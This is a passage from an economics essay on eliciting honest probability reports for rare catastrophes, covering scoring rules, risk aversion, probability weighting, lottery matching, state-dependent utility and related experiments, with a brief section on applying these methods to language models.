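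Changing the payment does not always distinguish risk aversion from misperception. A report that changes with the stakes is evidence of risk aversion, but Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that a report distorted by risk aversion can also stay the same. Some utility functions, including logarithmic utility, have constant relative risk aversion, which means that multiplying every payment by the same number does not affect which gamble the person prefers. A forecaster who has logarithmic utility for the payment alone, ignoring her other wealth, would turn a belief of 0.1% into a report of 2.2% whether the maximum payment was $10 or $1,000.

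Telling the two apart is even harder with the log score. If the forecaster has exponential utility and receives *b* units of money for each point of log score, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's solution can be written as

log-odds of report = log-odds of belief/(1 + θ*b*)

This is the earlier equation for compression toward 50%, with a slope of 1/(1 + θ*b*). When θ*b* is 0.79, the slope is 0.56, which again turns 0.1% into 2%. At fixed stakes, her reports would match at every probability those of a forecaster who compresses by mistake. Halving *b* would raise the slope to 0.72 and lower her report to 0.7%, while the mistaken forecaster would still report 2%.

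### When the forecaster also reweights probabilities

If the payer knows the forecaster's utility function, he can choose payments whose utility to her equals the original score. Maximizing expected utility then means maximizing the expected score, so she reports her belief. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) shows that if she also weights probabilities when she evaluates the payments, she reports the resulting decision weights instead of her belief.

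Carvalho uses rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people rank outcomes from best to worst and give each one a *decision weight* in place of its probability. When there are two outcomes and both payments are gains, the better outcome gets the weight *W*(its probability) and the worse one gets whatever is left. A rule tailored to the forecaster's utility leads her to report these weights. One common formula for *W*, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is

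*W*(*p*) = *p*^γ/(*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% and earns more if it doesn't happen. The better outcome then has a probability of 99.9%, and if γ is 0.63, she gives it a weight of 98.0%. She reports the remaining 2.0% as the probability of a catastrophe, even though her payment fully corrects for risk aversion.

Her report can also depend on whether the payer presents the payments as gains or losses. If they are losses, such as deductions from money she already holds, the theory applies the weighting function directly to the probability of the worse outcome. With the same γ, she would report *W*(0.1%), or 1.3%. If the payments are gains, the much milder curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to racetrack prices would produce a report of only 0.16%.

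Carvalho interprets decision weights as a cognitive bias and warns against treating them as beliefs. Someone who knows *W* can calculate the 0.1% from the 2.0%. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* tests this kind of correction in the laboratory.

### How little a misreport costs

Even a risk-neutral forecaster who handles probabilities perfectly loses almost no money under the Brier score by reporting one small probability instead of another. If she believes 0.1% and says 1%, her expected score worsens by 0.000081, which lowers her expected payment by 0.8 cents when the maximum is $100.

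Her expected log score worsens by about 0.0067. This is not directly comparable to the Brier loss, because the log score has no lower limit. To put the two on a similar scale, suppose the payer accepts only reports between 0.01% and 99.99%, and sets the log payments so that the best and worst differ by $100. The misreport then costs her about 7 cents, nine times as much as under the Brier score. The time it takes to think about the difference between 0.1% and 1% is probably worth more, as is any benefit from appearing prudent.

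Rounding may matter more than either loss. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 0.1% but can enter only whole percentages. Under the Brier score, her best report is 0%, which raises her expected loss by only 0.000001 compared with reporting 0.1%. Under the log score, her best report is 1%, because 0% risks an infinite loss. Two honest forecasters with the same belief could therefore report 0% and 1% if they were scored by different rules, and neither answer would reveal the 0.1%.

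Larger payments would help, but the maximum Brier payment would have to be about $2,800 for reporting 2% instead of 0.1% to cost $1 on average. Leonard Savage, who developed much of the theory of scoring rules, thought it was tolerable to assume risk neutrality "if only moderate sums of money are involved", in a passage Carvalho quotes. For rare events, moderate sums leave almost no penalty for misreporting, but raising them can make risk aversion more important.

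The small errors are also easy to overlook in experiments. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, found little distortion under a form of the Brier score, but measured how people responded to its payments only at probabilities from 10% to 90%. In 79% of decisions, the report was within 5 percentage points of the corrected belief. A report of 2% from someone who believes 0.1% would also be within that margin.

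### Brier score or log score?

Forecasters disagree about which score to use for rare events. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and compare a forecast of zero with a forecast of 1 in 400. The zero forecast gets the better Brier score on average, because it is off by 0.1 percentage points and the other is off by 0.15. Jewson considers the zero forecast a failure and the 1 in 400 forecast a reasonable attempt.

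Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, attribute the disagreement between the Brier and log scores to the difference between absolute and relative error. For any event with a true probability below 50%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above every forecast that is more than twice the true probability. The log score ranks zero below every other forecast. The two scores can also disagree on the numbers from the running example. If a type of catastrophe really had a 0.8% chance, the Brier score would rank a forecast of 0.1% above one of 2%, because 0.1% is off by 0.7 percentage points and 2% is off by 1.2. The log score would rank 2% above 0.1%, because 2% is too high by a factor of 2.5 and 0.1% is too low by a factor of 8.

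Jewson also says that the Brier score will "over-encourage" forecasts of zero. This objection applies when someone must choose between two imperfect forecasts, or when forecasters have to round. It does not apply to a risk-neutral forecaster who can report any probability, because the score is proper. Jewson acknowledges that the objection rests on intuition, and limits it to people who do not yet know what decisions they will make with the forecasts. People who do know can compare the forecasts by the decisions they lead to.

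The choice of score makes less difference when data are scarce. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% for the probability of an earthquake in each of 10,000 places. They declared a winner only if a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. When the true probability was 0.1%, the better forecast won 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% of the time under the log score. In almost all other cases, neither forecast won. The rates differ because the higher forecast needed 13 earthquakes to win under the Brier score and 12 under the log score. When the true probability was 0.033%, the better forecast won about 15% of the time under both scores.

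Serafini and colleagues recommend choosing a score according to the forecast's purpose, and suggest that the log score may be better for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. That is a good reason to use it to compare forecasts of catastrophe. But its losses are unlimited, which is a drawback when it determines what risk-averse forecasters are paid. In one experiment that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller describe, the researchers limited the losses by accepting only reports between 10% and 90%, so nobody could have reported a belief of 0.1%, or even 2%.

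### What better payments can achieve

A payer who knows exactly how risk-averse the forecaster is can correct for it. For two possible outcomes, Liu and Saona describe every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for someone with exponential utility and known risk aversion θ. They replace each payment *s* with exp(−θ*s*), which shrinks as the payment grows, so the forecaster wants its average to be as low as possible. For any fixed report, plotting this average against her belief gives a straight line. They prove that a rule is proper exactly when each of these lines touches a positive, downward-bending curve from above, at the belief that matches the report. This is Neyman's geometric argument for risk-neutral forecasters, with the curve and lines flipped vertically.

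For example, this version of the Brier score is proper for a given θ and keeps payments between 0 and 1:

payment = −(1/θ) × ln(exp(−θ) + (1 − exp(−θ))(*r* − *y*)²)

With θ = 3.1 and a maximum of $100, reporting 2% instead of 0.1% costs 27 cents if nothing happens and pays only $1.18 more if there is a catastrophe. That insurance is now too expensive even for this very cautious forecaster. But if the payer is wrong and she is risk-neutral, she will report 0.0045%, too low by a factor of 22. For probabilities near zero, misjudging θ by 0.7 doubles or halves the reported odds.

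Liu and Saona also find that only two kinds of rule work for every positive θ at once. One kind pays the same whatever the forecaster reports. The other pays a higher amount if the outcome she called more likely happens and a lower amount if it does not, and it can add a penalty for being wrong after a report of exactly 0% or 100%. This second kind reveals at most whether her belief is above or below 50%, since it would pay the same for reports of 0.1%, 2% and 40%.

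The proof starts with extremely risk-averse forecasters, who care only about the smallest payment they might receive. If one report had a better worst case than another, they would choose it regardless of their beliefs, so every report between 0% and 100% must have the same worst case. Among reports whose worst case occurs under the same outcome, the payment for the other outcome must also be equal, or everyone would choose the one that paid most. That leaves at most two pairs of payments. The forecaster must switch between them at a belief of 50% whatever her θ, which is possible only if the pairs contain the same two payments with the outcomes swapped.

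This theorem assumes exponential utility and requires exact honesty from everyone, including people with extreme risk aversion. A payer who only wants to reduce the distortion for small probabilities can keep the ordinary Brier rule and add a bonus of $99.80, paid if the catastrophe happens. The bonus does not depend on the report, so the rule is still proper for a risk-neutral forecaster. An honest report of 0.1% now pays about $100 either way, so a risk-averse forecaster with that belief has nothing to insure against. With θ = 3.1, a forecaster who believes 2% reports 1.8%. However, the bonus causes a large distortion for larger probabilities, and the same forecaster would report a belief of 50% as 21%.

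A rule that encourages a forecaster to do research may also fail to elicit an exact number. Liu and Saona consider a forecaster who can pay to learn more before reporting. They look for the rule with payments between 0 and 1 that gives her the strongest incentive to learn more, when the payer knows her θ and her initial belief. They find that a rule with only two sets of payments, one for reports below her initial belief and one for reports above it, is always among the best. If she started at 1%, this rule would give her a reason to investigate, but would pay the same for a report of 0.1% as for one of 0.5%.

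The limits extend beyond exponential utility. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no rule with fixed payments for each report and outcome can elicit the probability of an event from every person who maximizes expected utility. They explain that the payer sees only one outcome but has two unknowns, the person's belief and her utility function. In 2011, Nicolas Lambert reached a similar conclusion for a broader group, people whose choices between gambles depend only on how likely they think each payoff is. According to Liu and Saona's summary of his result, fixed payments can generally reveal only whether such a person thinks an event is more likely than not.

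Lambert also showed that a payer can elicit exact probabilities by randomizing between fixed prizes. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains why, using an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't must think the event has a 50% chance. Her attitude to risk does not matter, because the prize is the same in both cases. A fair lottery extends this to other probabilities. Someone who is indifferent between winning the prize if a catastrophe happens and winning it with one ticket out of 1,000 believes the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance. If she believed the chance was 2%, she would need 20 tickets to be indifferent.

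Schlag and van der Weele apply the same principle to scoring rules by rewarding the forecaster with a chance to win a prize instead of money. With the Brier score, she wins with probability 1 − (*r* − *y*)². Her expected utility is proportional to her overall chance of winning, so she does best to report her belief even if she is very risk-averse. If she weights probabilities, this works only if she combines the chances of the event and the lottery into one overall chance, and the experiments that Snowberg and Wolfers cite suggest that people often do not. The incentive is also as weak as before, because if she believes the probability is 0.1%, reporting 2% lowers her overall chance of winning by less than 0.04 percentage points.

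## Which methods remove risk attitude from a report, and do they work?

Economists have four ways to remove risk attitude from a reported probability. They can pay the forecaster in chances of winning a prize, correct her report using events with known odds, ask her to compare the event with a lottery, or estimate her risk attitude from other choices. In theory, any of these could recover a belief of 0.1% from someone who would otherwise say 2%, but experiments have hardly tested them on probabilities below 5%.

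### Correcting reports with known odds

Suppose a forecaster reports a 2% chance of a catastrophe under an ordinary Brier payment. The payer then pays her by the same rule to report the chances of dice rolls. If she also says 2% for a roll that has a 0.1% chance, he infers that she believes the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance. He does not need to know whether she is risk-averse or reweights probabilities, as long as her reports are distorted in the same way for both.

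*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* developed this correction in 2009. The researcher records the report, finds an event of known probability for which the respondent gives the same report, and takes that probability as the belief (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011, *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*).

In an early version of this method, Sonnemans and Offerman had people choose among 21 gambles, which paid what the scoring rule would pay for reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. If someone chose the 70% gamble for an event they knew had an 80% chance, the researchers converted that person's later reports of 70% to 80%. They drew straight lines between the measured points and assumed that people report 0% for impossible events. One participant's line was flat from 0% to 10%, so a report of 0% could have meant any belief in that range. The method uses the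 midpoint of the range, so it would convert this person's 0% to 5%, even if the true belief was 0.1%.

The 2009 experiment had 93 participants and used known probabilities in steps of 5 percentage points. Participants said 50% about three times as often as they should have. The experiment had no measurements between 0% and 5%, and filling that gap with a straight line gives poor estimates. The very cautious forecaster with θ = 3.1, who says 1.9% when she believes 0.1%, would say about 22.5% for an event with a known chance of 5%. A straight line from zero to that point converts her 1.9% to 0.43%, about four times what she believes.

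Smaller probabilities would be easy to add with three ten-sided dice, which give steps of 0.1%, or a draw from 10,000 tickets, which gives steps of 0.01%. But reports are noisy, and the correction can magnify the noise. If an expert compresses her log-odds with a slope of 0.56, a report of 2% corresponds to a belief of 0.1%, but 1% corresponds to 0.03% and 3% to 0.2%. Rounding to a whole percentage can change the inferred belief by a factor of two or three. The problem is smaller if the distortion comes from risk aversion. With θ = 3.1, beliefs of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% produce reports of 1.0%, 1.9% and 3.5%, so doubling the report only slightly more than doubles the inferred belief.

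The weight that someone gives an event can depend on whether it brings the better payment. Kothiyal and colleagues point out that under the ordinary Brier rule, a forecaster who thinks an event is unlikely always earns less if it happens, so the payer can't learn from her reports how she would weight it as the better outcome. To correct her reports, the payer has to assume that her beliefs in the event and in its absence add up to 100%. Kothiyal and colleagues avoid this assumption by adding a bonus if the event happens, so that it always brings the better payment. If the maximum Brier payment is $100, a bonus of $100 is enough. At 0.1%, this also removes nearly all the distortion from risk aversion, much like the $99.80 bonus discussed earlier. It does not remove distortion from probability weighting, but the payer can correct that with dice rolls that carry the same bonus. Kothiyal and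 colleagues support the rule with proofs and calculated examples, but did not test it on people.

The correction also assumes that people treat uncertain events like dice rolls. The instructions for the 2009 experiment, which Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues reproduce in Appendix D, use the example of a statement that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. Someone may think this has a 70% chance of being true and still prefer to bet on dice with a 70% chance, because the odds of the dice are known. The correction would then give a figure below 70%. Kothiyal and colleagues note that decision theorists disagree about whether this attitude to unknown odds is part of belief or preference. The odds of a global catastrophe are far less clear than those of a dice roll, so this attitude could greatly affect the corrected figure.

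### Paying in chances of a prize

Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui introduced a practical way to pay forecasters in chances of winning a prize in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). Once the outcome is known, a computer calculates the squared error of the report and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. Each dollar of a $100 Brier payment in effect becomes a one-percentage-point chance of winning, so a report of 2% gives her a 3.96% chance if the catastrophe happens.

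In early studies, Hossain and Okui found that paying people in chances of winning a prize brought their reports closer to the true probabilities than the usual Brier payment did. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that paying in chances made people report as if they were risk-neutral.

But a method can improve on the Brier payment and still produce many untruthful reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, measured how often this happens. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh reported the chance that it was red. The screen showed the correct answer, which was always 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. All participants read that an accurate report would give them the best chance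 of winning an $8 prize, but groups of about 60 received different amounts of further information.

| What participants learned about the payment | Wrong reports, all rounds | Wrong reports when the answer was not 50% | Reports too close to 50% when the answer was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
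| A description of the rule, without exact chances | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Showing people the exact incentives nearly doubled the share of wrong reports, and those reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In another group, people learned their chances of winning only from feedback after each round. Their share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

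The likely reason is that people can hedge with little loss in their overall chance of winning. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Several participants explained that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance whichever urn the computer had chosen. Someone who cares only about the overall chance of winning would not hedge, and the calculator helped some people see why. Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that 38% of the wrong reports came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the chances, and 37% from some other feature of the incentives. People's attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

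Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives without asking about beliefs. They asked 162 people to choose one of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, and told them that the red ticket in their pair had a 20% chance of counting and the blue one an 80% chance. About 51% chose a pair whose tickets had more equal chances of winning than those in the best pair, and 20% chose a pair with less equal chances.

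It is unclear whether researchers should therefore keep the incentives vague. People in the urn task needed no incentive to do well because they could copy the number on the screen, but a forecaster has no such number. Danz and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking for new estimates after showing people balls from the chosen urn. Among people with full information about the incentives, 33% of these estimates were off by more than 15 percentage points, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other groups. This difference is much smaller than in the copying task. But people with full information still moved to exactly 50% more often, in 11.6% of cases compared with 2.9% for those who knew only that accuracy was best.

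The distortion also changed the result of a study of real beliefs. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which people estimated their chance of winning an arithmetic contest. Without exact information about the incentives, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when participants had that information.

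In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias toward 50%. This checks the original analysis but does not show whether the bias would appear in a new group of people.

The lowest known probability in the urn experiment was 20%, so the size of the bias at 0.1% is unknown. With full information, the average report moved 15% of the way to 50% when the answer was 30% or 70%, and 29% of the way when it was 20% or 80%. If reports also moved 29% of the way from 0.1%, the average would be about 14.5%. Moving only 4% of the way would produce an average of about 2%. This could happen if 96 out of 100 people reported 0.1% and the other four hedged by reporting 50%. The median would still be 0.1%, which is a good reason to use medians for rare events, although they do not help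 if most people hedge a little.

### Matching the event with a lottery

In 2009, Edi Karni proposed a way to find the lottery that a forecaster considers as good as a bet on the event. She reports a probability *r*, and a computer then draws a number *x* between 0% and 100%. If *x* is no higher than *r*, she gets a bet that wins a prize if the event happens. If *x* is higher, she gets a lottery with an *x* chance of the same prize. An honest report always gets her the option she thinks is better. If she believes 0.1% but reports 2%, and the computer draws 1%, she gets the bet, which she thinks has a 0.1% chance of winning, instead of a lottery with a 1% chance.

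*Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) explains why the payer must actually run the lottery instead of paying its average value. Suppose the prize is $100 and the forecaster's utility is the square root of her payment. If she believes the event has a 0.1% chance, she values the bet at a hundredth of a cent, although its average payment is 10 cents. Comparing the bet with sure payments would therefore suggest that she believed 0.0001%. Offering the same prize in the bet and the lottery avoids this error. Unlike binarized scoring, comparing the two directly also cancels out probability weighting, provided that she gives the event and the lottery the same weight when she thinks they are equally likely.

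Like other methods, lottery matching provides little incentive to be precise about small probabilities. With a $100 prize, reporting 2% instead of 0.1% costs the forecaster only 1.8 cents on average, because the computer rarely draws a number between them. Drawing *x* from a narrower range, such as 0% to 5%, raises the average cost to 36 cents. The forecaster also wins much less often, so the payer can raise the prize to $2,000 without spending more on average, and the misreport then costs her about $7.20. However, the range might influence her answer, and anyone who believes the probability is above 5% can only report the maximum.

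It is less clear how precisely people can match a lottery to their belief. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, says the method can be presented as a list of choices. For a rare catastrophe, each row could offer either a bet on the catastrophe or a lottery with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 winning tickets out of 10,000. Someone who prefers the bet to 5 tickets but prefers 20 tickets to the bet believes the probability is between 0.05% and 0.2%. The arithmetic works at any scale, but people may not have a clear preference between the bet and 10 tickets. If the prize is $100, 10 extra tickets are worth only 10 cents on average.

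For some decisions, a single row is enough. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a forecaster's belief is above the threshold that matters, because the payer can then make mistakes more expensive. The regulator who should act when the probability exceeds 1% could ask her to choose between a bet on the catastrophe and a 1% chance of $100. If she believes the probability is 0.1%, betting on the catastrophe costs her 90 cents on average. That is 25 times what she would lose by reporting 2% under a Brier payment with a $100 maximum. Her choice would not reveal whether she believes 0.1% or 0.5%, but the regulator's decision would be the same.

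Danz and colleagues mention an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith in which a version of lottery matching did better than other methods, but the only known starting probability was 50%. Matching also doesn't remove non-monetary reasons for preferring one of the bets. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, people who used the method to report beliefs about themselves overstated those beliefs by 18% because they valued control over the outcome. At least 68% of what would normally look like overconfidence was deliberate overreporting. People could instead understate the probability of a catastrophe if they dislike holding a bet that pays when others die.

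Researchers disagree about whether any of these payments work better than simply asking. Danz and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen as evidence that paying for accuracy gives better results than unpaid questions. More recently, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared binarized scoring, lottery matching and unpaid questions online. Their paper, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, reports that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not always produce better data. However, the researchers gave participants the probabilities, which people can repeat without being paid, so the experiment may understate how much incentives help with questions that take effort to answer.

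### Estimating risk attitude separately

Steffen Andersen, John Fountain, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström published a statistical alternative in 2014. Participants choose between lotteries with known odds, and also report or bet on the probability of an uncertain event. The researchers then estimate the risk attitude and belief that together best explain all the answers. This requires no special payment rule, and the estimate of a person's belief includes the uncertainty about her risk attitude.

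Suppose a forecaster reports 1.9% under a Brier payment of up to $100. In a separate task, she values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at $21. With exponential utility, this implies θ is 3.1 and her belief is 0.1%. If she had valued the coin flip at $28, θ would be 2 and the same report would imply a belief of 0.29%. A $7 difference in one answer therefore roughly triples the estimate. Researchers often measure risk attitude too coarsely to detect a difference that small. One list in Danz and colleagues' experiment compared an even chance of $8 with sure amounts in steps of 80 cents. On a $100 scale, the steps would be $10, too wide to distinguish $21 from $28. More questions would help, but they would not show whether exponential utility is the right formula.

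Probability weighting adds a larger uncertainty. Unless the lottery choices reveal how the person weights probabilities near 0.1%, researchers must extrapolate from larger probabilities. The Tversky–Kahneman formula with γ = 0.63 and Prelec's formula with an exponent of 0.65, which Kothiyal and colleagues use as an illustration, give almost the same weights at moderate probabilities but diverge near zero.

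| Known probability | Tversky–Kahneman weight | Prelec weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Telling the two formulas apart at 10% would take a great many choices. But if the researchers infer that an event has a weight of 2%, one formula implies a belief of 0.21% and the other 0.03%, so the estimate would depend mainly on which formula they chose. Including lotteries with chances of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% would reduce this problem, although the prizes would have to be large for people to take the choices seriously.

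### Applying the methods to language models

A language model can't spend money, so a chance to win $8 gives it no obvious reason to be accurate. The correction based on known odds doesn't need a prize, though. It is also easier to use with a model than with a person, because a researcher can ask a model about thousands of events with a 0.1% chance and average out much of the noise.

Choosing those events is difficult. If the question says that one ticket in 1,000 wins, the model can answer 0.1%, as Danz and colleagues' participants could copy the number on the screen. A better test would use events whose frequency researchers know but the model has to estimate, such as rare equipment failures. But an error might then come from a lack of knowledge instead of a distorted report. The correction would also fail if post-training had taught the model to be especially cautious about catastrophes,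 because questions about equipment failures might not trigger that caution.

Binarized scoring would mostly add noise to standard reinforcement learning. Developers could apply it by replacing a Brier reward with a random reward that has the same average. But standard reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its average reward, so developers who use it already treat the model as risk-neutral.

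Lottery matching can easily be put to a language model as a question. A researcher can ask whether a catastrophe by 2050 is more likely than drawing the one winning ticket out of 1,000, then change the number of winning tickets until the answer switches. If the model gives 2% when asked directly but switches at one winning ticket, its answers are inconsistent and the 2% needs explaining. If it switches at 20, the answers agree, but both could still reflect the same learned caution. Without a prize, the comparison is just another report. Joint estimation also needs choices whose consequences matter to the model, so tests of models' choices have to establish a model's preferences as well as its beliefs.

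## What if the catastrophe changes what the reward is worth?

Paying in chances of a prize, correcting reports with dice, matching an event with a lottery and estimating risk attitude separately all require the reward to be worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. That assumption is reasonable when the event is the color of an urn, but much less so when it is a financial collapse that would leave her poor or an extinction that would leave nobody to pay her. Economists say that a person has *state-dependent utility* when the value of a reward to her depends on which event happens.

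### How the value of money enters the report

The analysis goes back to a 1988 paper by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) presents it as covering scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the expert has to price it. All three methods can mismeasure the expert's probability when she has a *stake* in the event, meaning that her wealth depends on it for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

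Suppose a payer offers a forecaster small Brier payments. Let *k* be the value to her of an extra dollar after the disaster, divided by its value if there is no disaster. Small payments barely change her wealth, so *k* takes the place of the ratio of marginal utilities in the earlier formula for risk aversion. If her belief is *p*, her best report *r* satisfies

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

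The reported odds are the believed odds times *k*, and the log score gives the same result.

| Value of money after the disaster (*k*) | Report if she believes 0.1% | Report if she believes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/20 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 29% |

With *k* = 20, the arithmetic is the same as for an agent who treats a missed catastrophe as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But this forecaster's motive is to move money to the situation in which she would need it most, and she does not care whether anyone misses the catastrophe.

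With logarithmic utility, *k* reaches 20 only if the disaster cuts her spending by 95%. With a relative risk aversion of 4, a common assumption in finance, a cut of 53% is enough. But *k* can also be below 1, for example if the banks are closed and the shops are empty. A stated 2% could therefore come from a belief of 0.1% with *k* = 20, or from a belief of 29% with *k* = 1/20.

If she could collect nothing after the catastrophe, *k* is 0 and her best report is 0% whatever she believes. But the incentive to report 0% is weak. With a maximum payment of $100, saying 2% instead costs her only 4 cents if the world survives, so she can state almost any small probability of extinction for practically nothing.

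A payer who knew *k* could cancel it by dividing the disaster payment by *k*, unless *k* is 0. But if he assumed *k* was 20 when it was really 1, a forecaster who believed 0.1% would report 0.005%. Kadane and colleagues find that reports approach beliefs as payments shrink, but only if the expert has no stake in the outcome. If she has one, smaller payments don't help, because her *k* depends on what the disaster would do to her life, not on the size of the payment.

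Lottery matching fails in the same way. A bet that pays a prize after the disaster is worth *p* × *k* to her. A lottery that pays the same prize with probability *x* is worth *x* × (*pk* + 1 − *p*), since she might win it whether or not the disaster happens. She is indifferent when the odds of *x* are *k* times the odds of *p*, so a belief of 0.1% again comes out as 2%. Using her reports about dice rolls to correct for this would not work, because the result of a roll does not change how much she values the prize. She would report 0.1% for a dice outcome with that probability and 2% for the disaster, so the correction would not change the 2%. Kiefer, who showed how outside randomness can remove the effect of risk aversion, calls state preference "a very difficult problem".

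### Prices that mix probability with need

In financial markets, a contract that pays $1 in a disaster should cost roughly the probability of the disaster times the relative value of money when it happens. The economist Robert Barro used this idea in 2006 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe government debt. He counted 60 economic collapses in 35 countries during the twentieth century, a rate of about 1.7% a year. Output per person fell by at least 15% in each, and by 29% on average.

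With a relative risk aversion of 4, a dollar is worth about 3.9 times as much to someone whose spending has fallen by 29%. A contract that paid out in such a collapse would therefore trade as if the probability were 6.4%, even if every trader believed it was 1.7%. Shares, by contrast, lose value when people need money most, so investors demand a high return for holding them.

The same contract price would also fit traders who believe the probability is 6.4% and value money equally whether or not the catastrophe happens. Barro could choose between these explanations because he had a century-long record of economic collapses, but no such record exists for global catastrophes.

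### Why more choices may not reveal the belief

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that even many bets of different kinds may not separate belief from need. In the standard theory, probabilities and values affect choices only through their products. If someone multiplies the odds of the disaster by 20 and divides the value of everything that could happen in it by 20, the ranking of actions stays the same. An agent who gives the disaster a probability of 0.1% and has *k* = 20 will therefore make the same choices as one who gives it about 2% and has *k* = 1. Any probability between 0% and 100% fits the same choices, as long as the values change to compensate.

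The usual solution is to assume that some reward has the same value whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used currencies to show the problem with this assumption. Suppose a yen would buy 20 times as many dollars after the disaster as it would otherwise. If the forecaster's bets in dollars imply a probability of 0.1%, her bets in yen will imply about 2%, and her choices can satisfy all the usual requirements of rationality in both currencies. Her belief is 0.1% if dollars keep their value to her and about 2% if yen do, but we cannot tell which from her bets.

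If we define belief as the probability that best explains how an agent acts, many probabilities will explain the same actions equally well unless we can independently establish what the rewards are worth.

Edi Karni, who proposed the lottery-matching method, has worked on this problem since the 1980s. With David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, he suggested also using choices under hypothetical probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks the forecaster how much she would pay for a contract worth $1 if the disaster happens, imagining that it has a known 1% chance. She should offer 1 cent if *k* is 1, but almost 17 cents if *k* is 20. Once the researcher knows *k*, he can work out her belief from her real bets. However, nobody observes the hypothetical choice, and she may not know how much she would value money in a disaster she has never experienced.

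Another solution, which goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze, uses actions that affect whether the event happens. Suppose the forecaster would pay $1 for a measure that lowers the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points, and $10 for one that removes the threat entirely. If these sums are small compared with her wealth, she must believe the chance of disaster is ten times 0.01 points, or 0.1%. If she believed it was 2%, she would pay $200 to remove the threat. The severity of the disaster changes both payments by the same proportion, so it cancels out. The method requires her to trust the figure of 0.01 points, which is difficult when nobody has seen the disaster or tested the measure.

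### An experiment on stakes and hedging

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the effect of stakes on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants considered 30 results of rolling two ten-sided dice, with known chances from 3% to 90%. For each result, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments based on the Brier score, worth up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9). In two groups, participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the result occurred.

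The bonus makes the reward worth less to risk-averse people when the event happens, so it should lower their reports. It lowered them, but by less than the theory predicted. Without a bonus, people overstated chances below about 48% and understated higher ones. The smaller bonus should have moved this crossing point to 25%, but moved it only to 43%. With the larger bonus, people should have understated every chance, but they still overstated those below 39%. The fitted curves imply that people reported a 90% chance as 84% with no bonus, 79% with the smaller bonus and 74% with the larger one.

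At 3%, the lowest chance in the experiment, neither bonus made a detectable difference, so support for the theory is weak in the range that matters for catastrophes. The experiment also used only bonuses, whereas a catastrophe is a loss, which should push reports up. Multiplying all the Brier payments by ten had a much clearer effect on reports of small probabilities. According to the fitted curves, people then reported a 3% chance as about 33%, compared with 10% at the original payments. Another group, which made the same choices for imaginary money, gave less biased but noisier answers.

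People can also create a stake for themselves by betting on the event or insuring against it. Suppose the forecaster can bet any amount, in either direction, at odds of 49 to 1 against the event. She will keep betting until betting another dollar no longer appeals to her, which happens when her believed odds times her *k* equal 1 to 49. Those are also the odds she reports under the scoring rule, so she reports 2% whatever she believes, and her belief affects only the size of her bet.

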